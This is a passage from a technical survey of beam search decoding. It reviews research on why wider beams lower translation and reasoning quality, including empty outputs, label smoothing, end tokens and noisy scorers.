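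| 1 | 0.600 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.017 | 0.0096 |
| 9 | 0.0101 | 0.0086 |
| 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0077 |

A narrow beam drops the second output at the first step if enough other tokens have a probability above 0.02. A beam wide enough to keep that output to the end returns it, because it becomes more probable than the ordinary output at the last token. Both outputs are the same length, so length doesn't affect the result.

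Cohen and Beck describe the pattern in terms of discrepancies, which in heuristic search are steps that depart from the heuristic's top-ranked choice. Here that choice is the most probable next token, and a discrepancy is large if the chosen token is much less probable. They propose forbidding large discrepancies, which eliminated the decline in their experiments. In the invented example, a rule against tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability would remove the second output at the first step, whatever the beam width.

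This remedy makes the search worse at finding the mode because it rules out some outputs no matter how probable they are. It deliberately introduces search errors similar to those a narrow beam makes as a side effect. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) argues that because narrow beams often produce coherent text from models whose mode is the empty string, their success must come partly from a bias in the search itself.

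The explanation is only partly independent of length. An end token at the first step is also a large discrepancy, and there are no later tokens to lower the score. In the ten-token model from "What can be proved about beam search", the end token has a probability of 0.01 at the first step and the most probable token has 0.60, so the one-tenth rule would ban the empty output as well. We therefore can't tell from the remedy's success how much of the decline came from premature endings and how much from outputs of normal length. The rule would also miss some translations that are too short. If the end token has a probability of 0.15 after a complete clause and the top token has 0.50, the output can stop there without a large discrepancy.

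Cohen and Beck present their hypothesis as a generalisation of earlier ones. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* reports that previous work on captioning had found that wider beams made captions worse and less varied, and had attributed this to overfitting. In translation, *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* traced at least part of the decline to copied source sentences in the training data (see "Training experiments on the cause of short outputs"). A copy fits the pattern well, because its first word is improbable in a translation but the rest is easy to predict. Yang, Huang and Ma object that such copies can't explain the decline in Chinese–English translation, because they occur only in the data for European languages.

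### Translations in the wrong language

Wider beams can also make a model translate into the wrong language. In *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024) tested a transformer trained to translate between English and ten other languages. They used it to translate directly between pairs of those ten languages, such as German and French, which were never paired in its training data. They then checked the language of each output with a language-identification program.

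| Direction | BLEU at widths 5, 10, 20 | Outputs in the wrong language at widths 5, 10, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| German–French | 17.3; 16.1; 14.3 | 23.1%; 31.7%; 41.4% |
| Czech–German | 15.4; 15.0; 14.2 | 12.3%; 17.4%; 22.0% |

Across twelve directions, the average share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 22.9% at width 5 to 31.3% at width 20. The share reached 62.7% for French–German but stayed at about 2% for Estonian–Romanian. Nearly all of these outputs were in English or the source language, and those in the source language were mostly copies of the input.

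A French sentence saying that "we" now have an excellent relationship shows the process step by step. The model was supposed to translate it into German, and the first token of the English version had a probability of only about 3%. At width 5, English hypotheses stayed in the beam for the first three steps but then tended to drop out. At width 20, they fell out of the top five at the fourth step but took the lead by the seventh because their later tokens were highly probable. The finished English sentence was more probable than the German one that the narrower beam returned. This is the pattern Cohen and Beck describe, and here it occurs in outputs that are not unusually short.

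Length cannot explain much of the decline here. The search already used a length penalty of 1.0, which in the software used divides each complete output's score by its length. There were also enough wrong-language outputs to account for the whole loss. If BLEU fell in proportion to the share of outputs in the right language, it would drop to about 13.2 for German–French and 13.7 for Czech–German at width 20. The actual scores were higher, at 14.3 and 14.2. The estimate is rough because BLEU is not an average of sentence scores.

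Yang, Lee and Tadepalli then added the language-identification program's prediction to the beam's score. Averaged over the twelve directions, the share of wrong-language outputs fell from 22.9% to 7.7% and BLEU rose by 1.1. For German–French, BLEU rose from 17.3 to 20.7.

### Newer translation models

A wider beam still helps many languages in more recent systems, at least up to a width of 7. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) compared widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. They translated 997 English sentences into each of 124 languages and scored the results with chrF++, which counts character sequences shared with a reference translation. About half the languages did best at width 7. Averaged over all languages, quality generally rose with width on chrF++,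 BLEU and COMET.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Hirak and colleagues stopped at a width of 7 because previous work had found very wide beams ineffective, and several of the 2016 systems also improved up to widths well above 7. In the new results, the best width differed greatly between languages, which is a reason not to use one width for all of them.

More probable translations were not reliably better. Hirak and colleagues examined what predicted the gains in probability and quality when the beam widened from 1 to 7, across seven source languages and 52 target languages. Probability rose more for target languages with less text on the web, but quality, measured by chrF++, rose more for those with more. This may be because the model's probabilities are a poorer guide to quality in languages it has seen little of. The factors they examined, which also included word order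 and word structure, explained about half of the variation in the probability gains but only 9% of that in the quality gains.

They also tested Tower+ 9B, a general language model further trained for translation. A wider beam increased the probability of its outputs most for languages that the model does not officially support. They analysed its translation quality only at width 7, so the results don't show whether a wider beam made the translations better.

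### Reasoning models

Wider beams have not helped on difficult reasoning questions. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply at widths above 2. It fell less sharply for models without special training in reasoning, and stayed flat or fell for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

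The cause is hard to identify because Agarwal and colleagues give no scoring formula or stopping rule for their beam search. They describe it in one sentence, as keeping a set of high-probability partial hypotheses and updating it as the text grows. They ran the models through a commercial API and say they chose methods suited to such access. Ordinary beam search needs the probabilities of the possible next tokens after every partial output, which not every API provides. Their settings also include a sampling temperature for every model, although ordinary beam search involves no random sampling. The results may therefore come from a different procedure than the one used in the translation studies. Their detailed results also omit beam search scores for one of the eight models, DAPO-32B.

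Their token counts suggest that stopping too early was not the main problem. At width 8, beam search on QwQ-32B averaged 13,400 tokens, while independently sampled answers averaged about 13,300. For DeepSeek's chat model, the figures were 6,300 and about 4,000. Beam search was shorter only on Qwen3-235B, at 4,100 tokens compared with about 4,500. That small difference can hardly explain why beam search solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with this model, while a majority vote over eight sampled answers solved 83.3% with about the same number of tokens.

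### Choosing among noisy scores

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied a beam search that extends answers one reasoning step at a time, with each step about a paragraph long. Each of the k partial answers in the beam gets k randomly sampled continuations. A scorer rates all k² candidates, and the search keeps the k highest-rated. At width 1, the model writes one sampled step after another and the scorer has no influence.

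Their explanation is that a larger pool gives bad candidates more chances to receive a score that is too high by luck. They treat each score as the candidate's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 incorrect ones by Δ. The highest score among the incorrect candidates then exceeds their true quality by roughly

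σ √(2 ln(n − 1))

on average, while the single correct candidate gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest pool at which they expect the search to help:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates, but a beam of width 2 compares four. If Δ is 2.5 times σ, the limit is about 24, which is more than the 16 candidates that a beam of width 4 compares.

This mechanism differs from a preference for short outputs. In the account given by Dalal and colleagues, a candidate may win because of random error in its score, which could happen even if all candidates had the same length. Ordinary beam search over tokens scores candidates by their exact log-probability, so random error does not explain why a wide beam returns an empty translation.

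To test the account, they kept the models and the search the same and changed the scorer. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token and so does not automatically favour short texts. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects.

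| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The comparison clearly shows that the benefit of a wider beam depends on the scorer. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ and σ independently. They used the same accuracy results that the formula was meant to explain to infer that the limit was width 1 for perplexity and at least width 4 for the reward model.

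Random error also can't explain why accuracy would fall below its level at width 1. If the scores were pure noise, choosing the highest-scoring candidate would be the same as choosing one at random, which is in effect what happens at width 1. If correct candidates score even slightly higher on average and the errors are otherwise alike, choosing the highest should do better than that. A real fall would therefore require a scorer that tends to give wrong steps higher scores, for example because they are fluent or repetitive. The fall may also not be real. Llama's drop of 5.4 points is only about one and a half times the combined standard error of the two figures, and Mistral's drop is even smaller relative to its standard error.

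### Search errors or model errors

Comparing beam widths shows which works best for one combination of model, score and stopping rule, but explaining why quality changed takes more information. Suppose a beam of width 50 returns a worse translation than a beam of width 5. If the worse translation has the higher log-probability, the cause is a model error. If it has the lower one, the wider beam made a search error that the narrower one avoided. BLEU falls in both cases, but recording the log-probabilities of both outputs, which the search already computes, would distinguish them.

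Even then, both outputs may be far less probable than the mode, so a level curve can be misleading. Forster and colleagues found that wider beams did not lower quality in word inflection, and their transformer's beam was already finding the mode. In the ten-token model, quality is just as stable up to width 42, but only because the beam is too narrow to keep the empty output. The beam can also be too narrow to find the mode in real translation models, since even a width of 100 missed most of the modes in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests.

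To find the cause, an experiment has to change something besides the beam width. Yang, Huang and Ma changed how outputs are scored and found that wider beams helped again, which suggested that the problem lay in comparing outputs of different lengths. Neither this change nor exact search, which removes all search errors, explains how the model came to give bad outputs such high probabilities. Finding that out requires changing how the model is trained.

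## Training experiments on the cause of short outputs

Training can make the empty translation the most probable output by giving too much probability to the end token at the first step or too little to good translations. Researchers have proposed causes of both kinds and tested most of them by changing the suspected cause and retraining the model.

### One token at a time

Local normalisation was among the earliest proposed causes of short outputs. An autoregressive model is locally normalised, meaning that at each step it divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next tokens. A globally normalised model instead scores whole outputs and divides the probability among them.

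Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, describe a system for suggesting chat replies that favoured short ones even after training on billions of examples. They explain this with the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct reply minus that of a wrong one. Suppose the correct reply y⁺ has several tokens and the wrong reply y⁻ has only one:

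margin = [log P(y₁⁺ | x) − log P(y₁⁻ | x)] + Σⱼ₌₂ log P(yⱼ⁺ | x, y₁⁺ … yⱼ₋₁⁺)

The bracket compares the two replies at the first token. The sum covers the rest of the correct reply, so it is always negative and falls with every token. Training makes the bracket positive, but increasing it further reduces the loss only slightly, and regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) works against any increase. The loss does not require the bracket to be large enough to outweigh the sum. A long correct reply can therefore score lower than a short wrong one, even though the model gives the correct first token a higher probability.

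Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the cause of short outputs by training models on 10,000 artificial sequences. Each sequence had a 0.4 probability of being a single 0 and a 0.6 probability of starting with 1 and continuing. They chose the probabilities of the later tokens so that the sequence of all 1s had a total probability of 0.54, whatever its length. A good model should therefore always rank it above the single 0. Without regularisation, a locally normalised model learned the same margin between the two as a globally normalised one. With strong regularisation, the locally normalised model ranked the single 0 first, and with weaker regularisation it made the same error at every length above two.

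The bias appeared only when regularisation kept the model from fitting the data, so the experiment is weaker evidence against local normalisation than it may seem. Sountsov and Sarawagi note that with unlimited data and capacity, a locally normalised model would represent all lengths faithfully. Local normalisation seems to make other imperfections more harmful to long outputs than to short ones.

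They also trained both kinds of model on Reddit comments and film subtitles and had them choose replies from a list of 100,000 common messages. In 27% of the locally normalised model's errors on Reddit and 21% on subtitles, the model gave the correct reply a higher probability than the chosen one at the token where they diverged, but a lower probability overall. Fewer than 2% of the errors were search errors. The locally normalised model never ranked a correct reply of more than eight tokens in its top five, while the globally normalised model sometimes did. But the globally normalised model also used a second network to read each candidate reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

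Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute short outputs to a related problem called label bias. The probabilities of all continuations of a partial output must add up to 1. If the model has given a partial output too high a probability, it can't correct the mistake later by making every continuation improbable.

They illustrate this with a system that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. When the system has read only *un*, either "a" or "an" could be correct. The probability of "a" is split between "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "an" passes all its probability to "autogyro". "An autogyro" can therefore be the most probable translation even if "an" was less probable than "a". The end token is an extreme case because nothing follows it, so its probability is never split.

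Sountsov and Sarawagi object that the usual proof of label bias assumes a system that sees only part of the input, while a neural translation model sees the whole source sentence. Murray and Chiang accept this difference but argue that a model can still misjudge the beginning of an output, especially if it was trained on little data. They tested this by training models on smaller portions of a dataset of about a million Russian–English sentence pairs.

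| Share of training data | BLEU at width 10 | BLEU at width 150 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.9 | 22.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 22.8 | 19.2 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 15.1 | 1.9 |

Murray and Chiang conclude that models trained on less data are more susceptible, but the table doesn't show a steady trend. The loss was largest with half the data and smallest with a tenth.

Local normalisation alone can't cause the problem, because some locally normalised models don't have it. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, translation quality peaked at beam width 4 and then dropped sharply, while the quality of grammar correction with the same kind of model levelled off after width 10.

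### Faulty training examples

Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can have a bad mode, as Yoshida and colleagues show with simple arithmetic. Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally common, and that errors in data collection replace a share ε of the training examples with one of M bad outputs, also equally common. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one a probability of ε/M. The bad outputs are more probable if

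ε > M / (M + N)

A very short sentence might have 20 good translations. With 10 possible bad outputs, the threshold is then one third. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, and with the same 10 bad outputs the threshold falls to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One faulty training example in a trillion would be more than enough to make the model's most probable output a bad one, even though only one in a trillion random samples from the model would be bad.

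The argument depends on the bad outputs having little variety. An input has only one possible empty output and one exact copy, so all the probability of either fault goes to a single text. Faults that can take many forms spread their probability over many texts. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. A sample from a perfect model would contain ten misspellings on average, but the most probable story would have none, because each word is more likely to be spelt correctly than not.

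*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* reports the most direct experiment on faulty data. Researchers started with 270,000 English–German sentence pairs with no copied sentences, then replaced a random share of the German translations with the English source sentences. When 1% of the pairs were copies, a beam of width 20 scored 3.3 BLEU lower than it did with a model trained without copies. With 10%, the score fell by more than half at every width tested except greedy search.

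Copies of the source sentence follow the pattern that Cohen and Beck describe, in which an improbable token is followed by probable ones. In an English–French model trained on ordinary data, 1% to 2% of which was copies, the probability of a copy's first token was close to that rate, but after three copied tokens the probability of continuing the copy was close to 1. Increasing the beam width from 1 to 20 raised the share of copies in the output from 2.6% to 3.5%.

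For the model trained without copies, BLEU rose rather than fell as the beam widened. On a much larger data set, filtering out suspicious pairs and rejecting outputs that overlapped heavily with the source greatly reduced the decline. The experiment supports the general argument about noise, but it doesn't show that noise causes short outputs, because the searches used length normalisation and the bad outputs were copies.

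Faulty training examples can't fully explain empty outputs. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every English–German pair with an empty side before training. A model that fit the remaining data perfectly would give the empty output zero probability. Yet when they translated 200 test sentences with a beam of width 512, about half of the outputs in each direction were empty.

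### Label smoothing

Shi and colleagues had trained those models with label smoothing, a common technique for keeping a model from becoming overconfident. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 1. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that target probability, usually 0.1, and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary.

Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that this limits the length of the mode. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model that meets the smoothed targets exactly gives every token a probability of at least 0.1/32,000 and at most about 0.9. Therefore:

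- The empty output has a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.
- An output of T tokens has a probability of at most about 0.9ᵀ.

At 121 tokens, 0.9ᵀ is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the empty output's minimum probability. Therefore, no output of 121 tokens or more can be the mode, however long the source sentence is and however certain the model is of each token.

Smoothing also makes shorter translations less probable. It lowers the log-probability of each token by about 0.105 (the logarithm of 0.9), which makes a 30-token translation about 24 times less probable. Shi and colleagues measured a closely matching drop of 0.10 to 0.11 in the average log-probability per token of the human translation, across four translation directions.

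In a German–English example without smoothing, a typical 20-word translation has a log-probability of about −8.0, compared with −8.9 for the empty output. Smoothing lowers the translation's log-probability to −10.2 but the empty output's only to −9.4, so the empty output becomes the more probable of the two.

Turning smoothing off reduces the problem without removing it. In the German–English test at width 512, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 43.0%. Liang and colleagues compared BLEU with and without smoothing when translating from English into four languages:

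| Target language | Smoothing, width 4 | Smoothing, width 200 | No smoothing, width 4 | No smoothing, width 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.5 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| German | 40.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| French | 39.1 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 35.5 |
| Chinese | 29.5 | 23.7 | 28.6 | 24.8 |

Widening the beam lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points with smoothing and 2.5 without it. Smoothing therefore accounts for about a quarter of the decline in these models, though hardly any of it in French.

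It is also possible to undo the smoothing after training. If p is the smoothed probability of a token and V the vocabulary size, the original is

(p − α/V) / (1 − α)

Real networks don't match their targets exactly, so some probabilities fall below α/V. Liang and colleagues set the resulting negative values to zero and rescaled the rest. For German at width 200, this raised BLEU from 37.2 to 38.0, close to the 38.2 of the model trained without smoothing.

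Subtracting 1,000 times as much raised the score further, to 39.3. An amount that large must do more than cancel the smoothing. It removes every token with a probability below about 0.3%, which would include many premature end tokens, so it acts much like Cohen and Beck's ban on very improbable tokens. Even then, a beam width of 200 scored about a point lower than a width of 4.

### Sentence lengths in the training data

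Long sentences are rare in most translation data, and wide beams harm translations of long sentences the most. In *Multi-Sentence Resampling*, Provilkov and Malinin (2021) examined this connection by training nearly identical transformers for French–English translation and English speech recognition.

Most of the drop in BLEU score came from a few outputs that ended early. In 3% of the translations, the output at width 400 was only the beginning of the output at width 5. These translations shrank from an average of 54 tokens to 9, and they lowered the overall score nearly three times as much as all the other translations that got worse combined.

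Wide beams began to do damage at reference lengths of about 30 tokens in translation and about 60 in speech recognition. This matches the training data, since only 30% of the translation examples had more than 30 tokens, while the speech data had many examples of up to 60. But the contrast fits an explanation based on ambiguity just as well. A recording usually has only one correct transcript, so a long transcript can keep a high probability where a long translation can't.

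In a second experiment, Provilkov and Malinin tested the effect of training-example length more directly by joining one to four randomly chosen sentence pairs into new examples, source to source and translation to translation. On French–English, the resulting model's score barely declined on long sentences at width 400, and at width 800 it scored higher than the ordinary model did at any width. The benefit at large widths was smaller on English–German, where the training set was about twenty times as large. Repeating long sentences more often in training, without joining any, helped only slightly.

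Joining sentences makes the training outputs longer and often puts full stops in the middle of them. A full stop is then no longer a strong sign that the output should end, and some of the improvement may come from this rather than from the added length.

Variation in translation length also seems to contribute to short outputs. German translations of English sentences with the same number of tokens vary widely in length. Shi and colleagues measured this variation as a perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely lengths that would give the same uncertainty. They then removed the pairs whose target length was unusual for the source length and retrained, this time without label smoothing.

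| Training data | Perplexity of target length | Empty outputs at width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, all pairs | 27.4 | 42.5% |
| English–German, most frequent 75% of lengths | 12.4 | 20.0% |
| English–German, most frequent 50% of lengths | 6.9 | 1.0% |
| Japanese–Chinese, all pairs | 12.0 | 2.0% |

The fall from 42.5% to 1.0% is one of the largest effects in these experiments, but its cause is unclear. A translation much shorter than its source is often incomplete or belongs to another sentence, so the filter probably removed many faulty examples too. Variation in length can't be the whole explanation, since the middle English–German set had about the same perplexity as the Japanese–Chinese data but ten times the share of empty outputs.

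The figure of 1.0% may also be too low. In the most strictly filtered model, the empty output had an average log-probability of −13.26, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 570,000. A beam of width 512 could easily drop such an improbable output at an early step, even if it were the mode. Exact search would show whether the figure is too low.

### The end token

The end token is surprisingly probable at the first step, given that it never occurs there in the training data. In the smoothed German–English model, its log-probability at that step was −9.4, compared with −17.7 for the least likely word. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of the same end token for outputs of every length.

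The network represents each token as a fixed vector (a list of numbers) and its current state as another vector. The better a token's vector matches the state, the more probable that token is. The end token's vector has to match the state very well at the right stopping point and very badly everywhere else. Shi and colleagues argue that a single vector can't separate the positions this sharply, so the end token gets some probability at positions where no training example ended, including the first.

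One experiment on the cause of short outputs added 512 end tokens to the vocabulary, one for each length. A ten-token translation had to finish with the end token for length ten, and the search stopped only at an end token that matched the current length. The experiment also turned off label smoothing for these tokens, which may have contributed to the result.

| Direction | Empty, one end token | Empty, separate end tokens | Length ratio, one end token | Length ratio, separate end tokens |
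|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 52.5% | 2.5% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| English–German | 52.5% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Chinese–Japanese | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.87 |

With separate end tokens, empty outputs almost disappeared regardless of beam width, because the log-probability of the empty output in the German–English model fell to −30.7. The translations were still 13% to 26% too short. Separate end tokens rule out lengths that never occur in training, but a five-token translation can still score higher than a better one of twenty tokens.

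Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, tried to prevent early endings at every position. For each position t in a human translation of T tokens, they checked whether the model gave more probability to stopping there than to writing the rest:

P(end | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) > P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

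If 30 tokens remain and each has a probability of 0.7, their combined probability is about 0.00002, so even a tiny end-token probability can exceed it. The "oversmoothing rate" is the share of positions where stopping is more probable than continuing with the rest of the sentence. It ranged from 34% to 56% in existing translation systems. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the beginning of a sentence is sometimes a complete sentence itself.

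Kulikov and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss at every position unless stopping there was less probable than the rest of the human translation by at least a small margin. After further training with this penalty, the share of positions where stopping was more probable fell to 3% in the best system and 17% in the worst. The models predicted the human translations about as well as before. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore differ greatly in how often they favour stopping early, so ordinary training only partly determines this.

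With a strong penalty, the average length of the translations hardly changed as the beam widened. BLEU still fell at large widths, though by less than before, and did not improve at the widths people normally use. Early endings are therefore only part of the reason wide beams harm translation. The rest may come from outputs of normal length, such as the ones Cohen and Beck describe.

### Letting several tokens be right

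If a sentence has two equally good translations, an ordinary model can give each at most half of the probability. *Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) introduced a training loss, SCONES, that removes this limit. For each token in the vocabulary, the model separately estimates the probability that the token is a valid continuation. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so several tokens can have a probability close to 1 at the same step.

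The training data usually contain only one translation of each sentence, so the model never learns directly which other tokens would also have been right. SCONES therefore treats all other tokens as wrong but can give them less weight:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(other token))

Here α is the weight on the other tokens and has nothing to do with label smoothing. If a token is the correct one in a share f of similar cases, the loss is lowest when

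p = f / (f + α(1 − f))

With α = 1, this gives p = f, as in an ordinary model. Lowering α to 0.2 helps long translations far more than empty ones. A token that is correct half the time then gets a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.5, so the probability of a translation of 20 such tokens rises from about 0.000001 to 0.026. The probability of the empty output can rise by at most a factor of five.

The experiments bear this out. Stahlberg and Kumar compared BLEU for beam search of width 4 and for exact search, with no label smoothing in any model:

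| Direction | Ordinary, width 4 | Ordinary, exact | SCONES (α = 0.2), width 4 | SCONES (α = 0.2), exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 39.6 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| English–German | 39.4 | 15.6 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Finnish–English | 27.7 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 26.7 |
| English–Finnish | 19.0 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Lithuanian–English | 26.9 | 14.2 | 27.9 | 25.6 |
| English–Lithuanian | 12.0 | 7.1 | 12.7 | 12.1 |

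Exact search lowered the ordinary models' scores by 5 to 24 points but the SCONES models' scores by at most 2.3. For 1% to 5% of sentences, the search on the SCONES models reached its limit of a million network runs, so Stahlberg and Kumar used the best translation found by then. Widening the beam also reduced search errors more in the SCONES model than in the ordinary one.

With α close to 1, exact search again produced translations that were far too short, with scores similar to the ordinary model's. This is strong evidence against local normalisation as the main cause, because a SCONES model is not locally normalised at any value of α but still produces short outputs when its token probabilities resemble an ordinary model's.

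Stahlberg and Kumar then varied the ambiguity of the task. They used an older statistical translation model to generate English translations of real German sentences. In the least random data, the same German word nearly always produced the same English word, while in the most random data the choice varied much more. With beam search of width 4, ordinary and SCONES models scored about the same at every level of randomness. With exact search, the ordinary model's scores fell heavily on the most random data, while the SCONES model with α = 0.2 lost much less. The randomness also affected how many English words each German word produced, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from that of varied length.

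SCONES achieves this by changing what the model estimates. A complete output's score is no longer its probability as a translation, so the highest-scoring output is not a mode in the usual sense. For everyday use, values of α above 0.2 worked better. When Stahlberg and Kumar tuned α for greedy search, the best values were between 0.5 and 1.0.

### Weighing the causes

Ambiguity is the most likely underlying cause, because it limits how probable even the best long output can be. The other causes matter because, when that limit is low, even a small probability on a short output can make it the most probable one. An end token with a probability of one in ten thousand at the first step does no harm in grammar correction, where the best output is usually far more probable, but it makes the empty output the most probable one for many long sentences in translation.

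None of the other suspected causes is necessary for the bias towards short outputs. The ordinary models that lost up to 24 points under exact search had no label smoothing, and Shi and colleagues still got empty outputs after removing every empty training example. Most remedies reduce the bias but don't eliminate it, because they leave the ambiguity in place. Turning off label smoothing, joining training sentences and penalising early endings each remove only one disadvantage of long outputs.

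SCONES with a small α comes closest to removing the effect, because exact search then does almost as well as a narrow beam. Separate end tokens nearly eliminate empty outputs but not short ones. Strict filtering by length may reduce empty outputs as much, but only exact search could confirm this.

These training experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and mostly concern translation models, so their figures may not hold for the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The 121-token limit, for instance, applies only to models trained with label smoothing. The argument about noise is more general because it requires only that the network fit its data well. Better training alone would not remove a bad mode caused by noise in the data, and might reproduce it more accurately.

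## How beam outputs differ from human text in length and variety

At commonly used beam widths, beam search translations are often about as long as human ones. However, beam outputs overuse common words and repeat the same phrases in loops when the task is open-ended. When one search returns several outputs, they also resemble one another.

### Measuring length and variety

The length ratio compares total lengths, so outputs that are too long can cancel out outputs that are too short. If half of the outputs are 20% too long and the other half 20% too short, the ratio is still about 1. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) therefore uses two averages. The average signed difference from the reference length shows whether outputs tend to be too long or too short, and the average absolute difference shows how far off a typical output is.

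Distinct-n, a common measure of variety, is the number of distinct n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The captions "a bird on a branch" and "a bird on a wire" together have ten words, five of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 0.5. They have eight pairs of adjacent words, five of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.625. The ratio falls as the amount of text grows because common words repeat, so short outputs can look more varied than long ones.

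Self-BLEU scores each output with BLEU, using the other outputs as references. A high score means that the outputs are alike.

### Length outside translation

In the translation tests by Wiher and colleagues, beams of width 5 and 10 gave outputs about as long as the references. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same with a beam of width 10. For summaries and dialogue replies, the length differences showed opposite trends. Wiher and colleagues conclude that length bias depends on the combination of task and search method.

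Beam outputs are often much too short in keyphrase generation, where a system reads a document and lists phrases that describe it. In *BSDAR*, Ni'mah, Menkovski and Pechenizkiy (2019) studied recurrent networks with a beam search that stopped once it had k complete phrases. The human-chosen phrases had one to five words, but the end token was often probable enough after the first word that the beam filled with phrases of one or two words. In one example with a width of 10, nine of the ten outputs were single words.

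Length normalisation moved the only two-word phrase in that example, "internet analysis", from seventh place to second, but the ten outputs stayed the same. Normalisation can reorder the phrases a search has completed, but it can't add longer ones the search never reached. Widening the beam to as many as 95 didn't help either.

Sountsov and Sarawagi tested beam widths of up to 15 for suggesting chat replies. Wider beams predicted short replies more accurately, but when the correct reply was longer than four tokens, accuracy fell at widths above 1 on Reddit comments and above 5 on film subtitles. Length normalisation produced longer replies but reduced accuracy on short ones.

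Stories can come out too short or too long. Wiher and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories from short prompts and counted how many ended in a loop, which is a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Stories ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 922 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 287 | 90.7% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 248 | 88.0% |
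| Random sampling | 579 | 0.1% |

Beam search can produce stories that are both too short and repetitive. The beam search stories were less than half as long as the random samples, yet most of them ended in a loop.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for tasks where the output length is fairly predictable, such as translation and summarisation, and advises against it for dialogue and stories. This advice agrees with the results on stories, but the keyphrase results show that beam search can still fail if it stops too early, even when output lengths fall within a narrow range.

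### Word statistics in translation

Eikema and Aziz, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, compared human translations, random samples from a model and beam search outputs. They trained models to translate English to and from German, Sinhala and Nepali, and set aside 6,000 sentence pairs per language from the training data for the comparison. Besides length, they measured how closely the frequencies of words, adjacent word pairs and word pairs with gaps between them matched the training data. The pairs with gaps capture some of the word order.

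In most cases the human translations matched the training data best, followed by the random samples and then the beam outputs. The random samples were also close in length to the human translations, while the beam outputs were usually shorter.

Random samples match these statistics as a collection, but one badly chosen word can spoil an individual translation. On German–English news, single samples averaged 26.6 on METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while beam search scored 39.4.

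The model often assigned low probability to beam outputs. For German and English news, the beam search translation appeared among 1,000 random samples for fewer than half of the sentences. For Sinhala and Nepali test sentences, it appeared for only 4.8% to 8.4%.

Some of this difference would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose human translators translate an adjective as "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. Random samples will contain both words in those proportions. But if nothing else in the sentence affects the choice, the most probable translation will always contain "big", so even an exact search would never produce "large".

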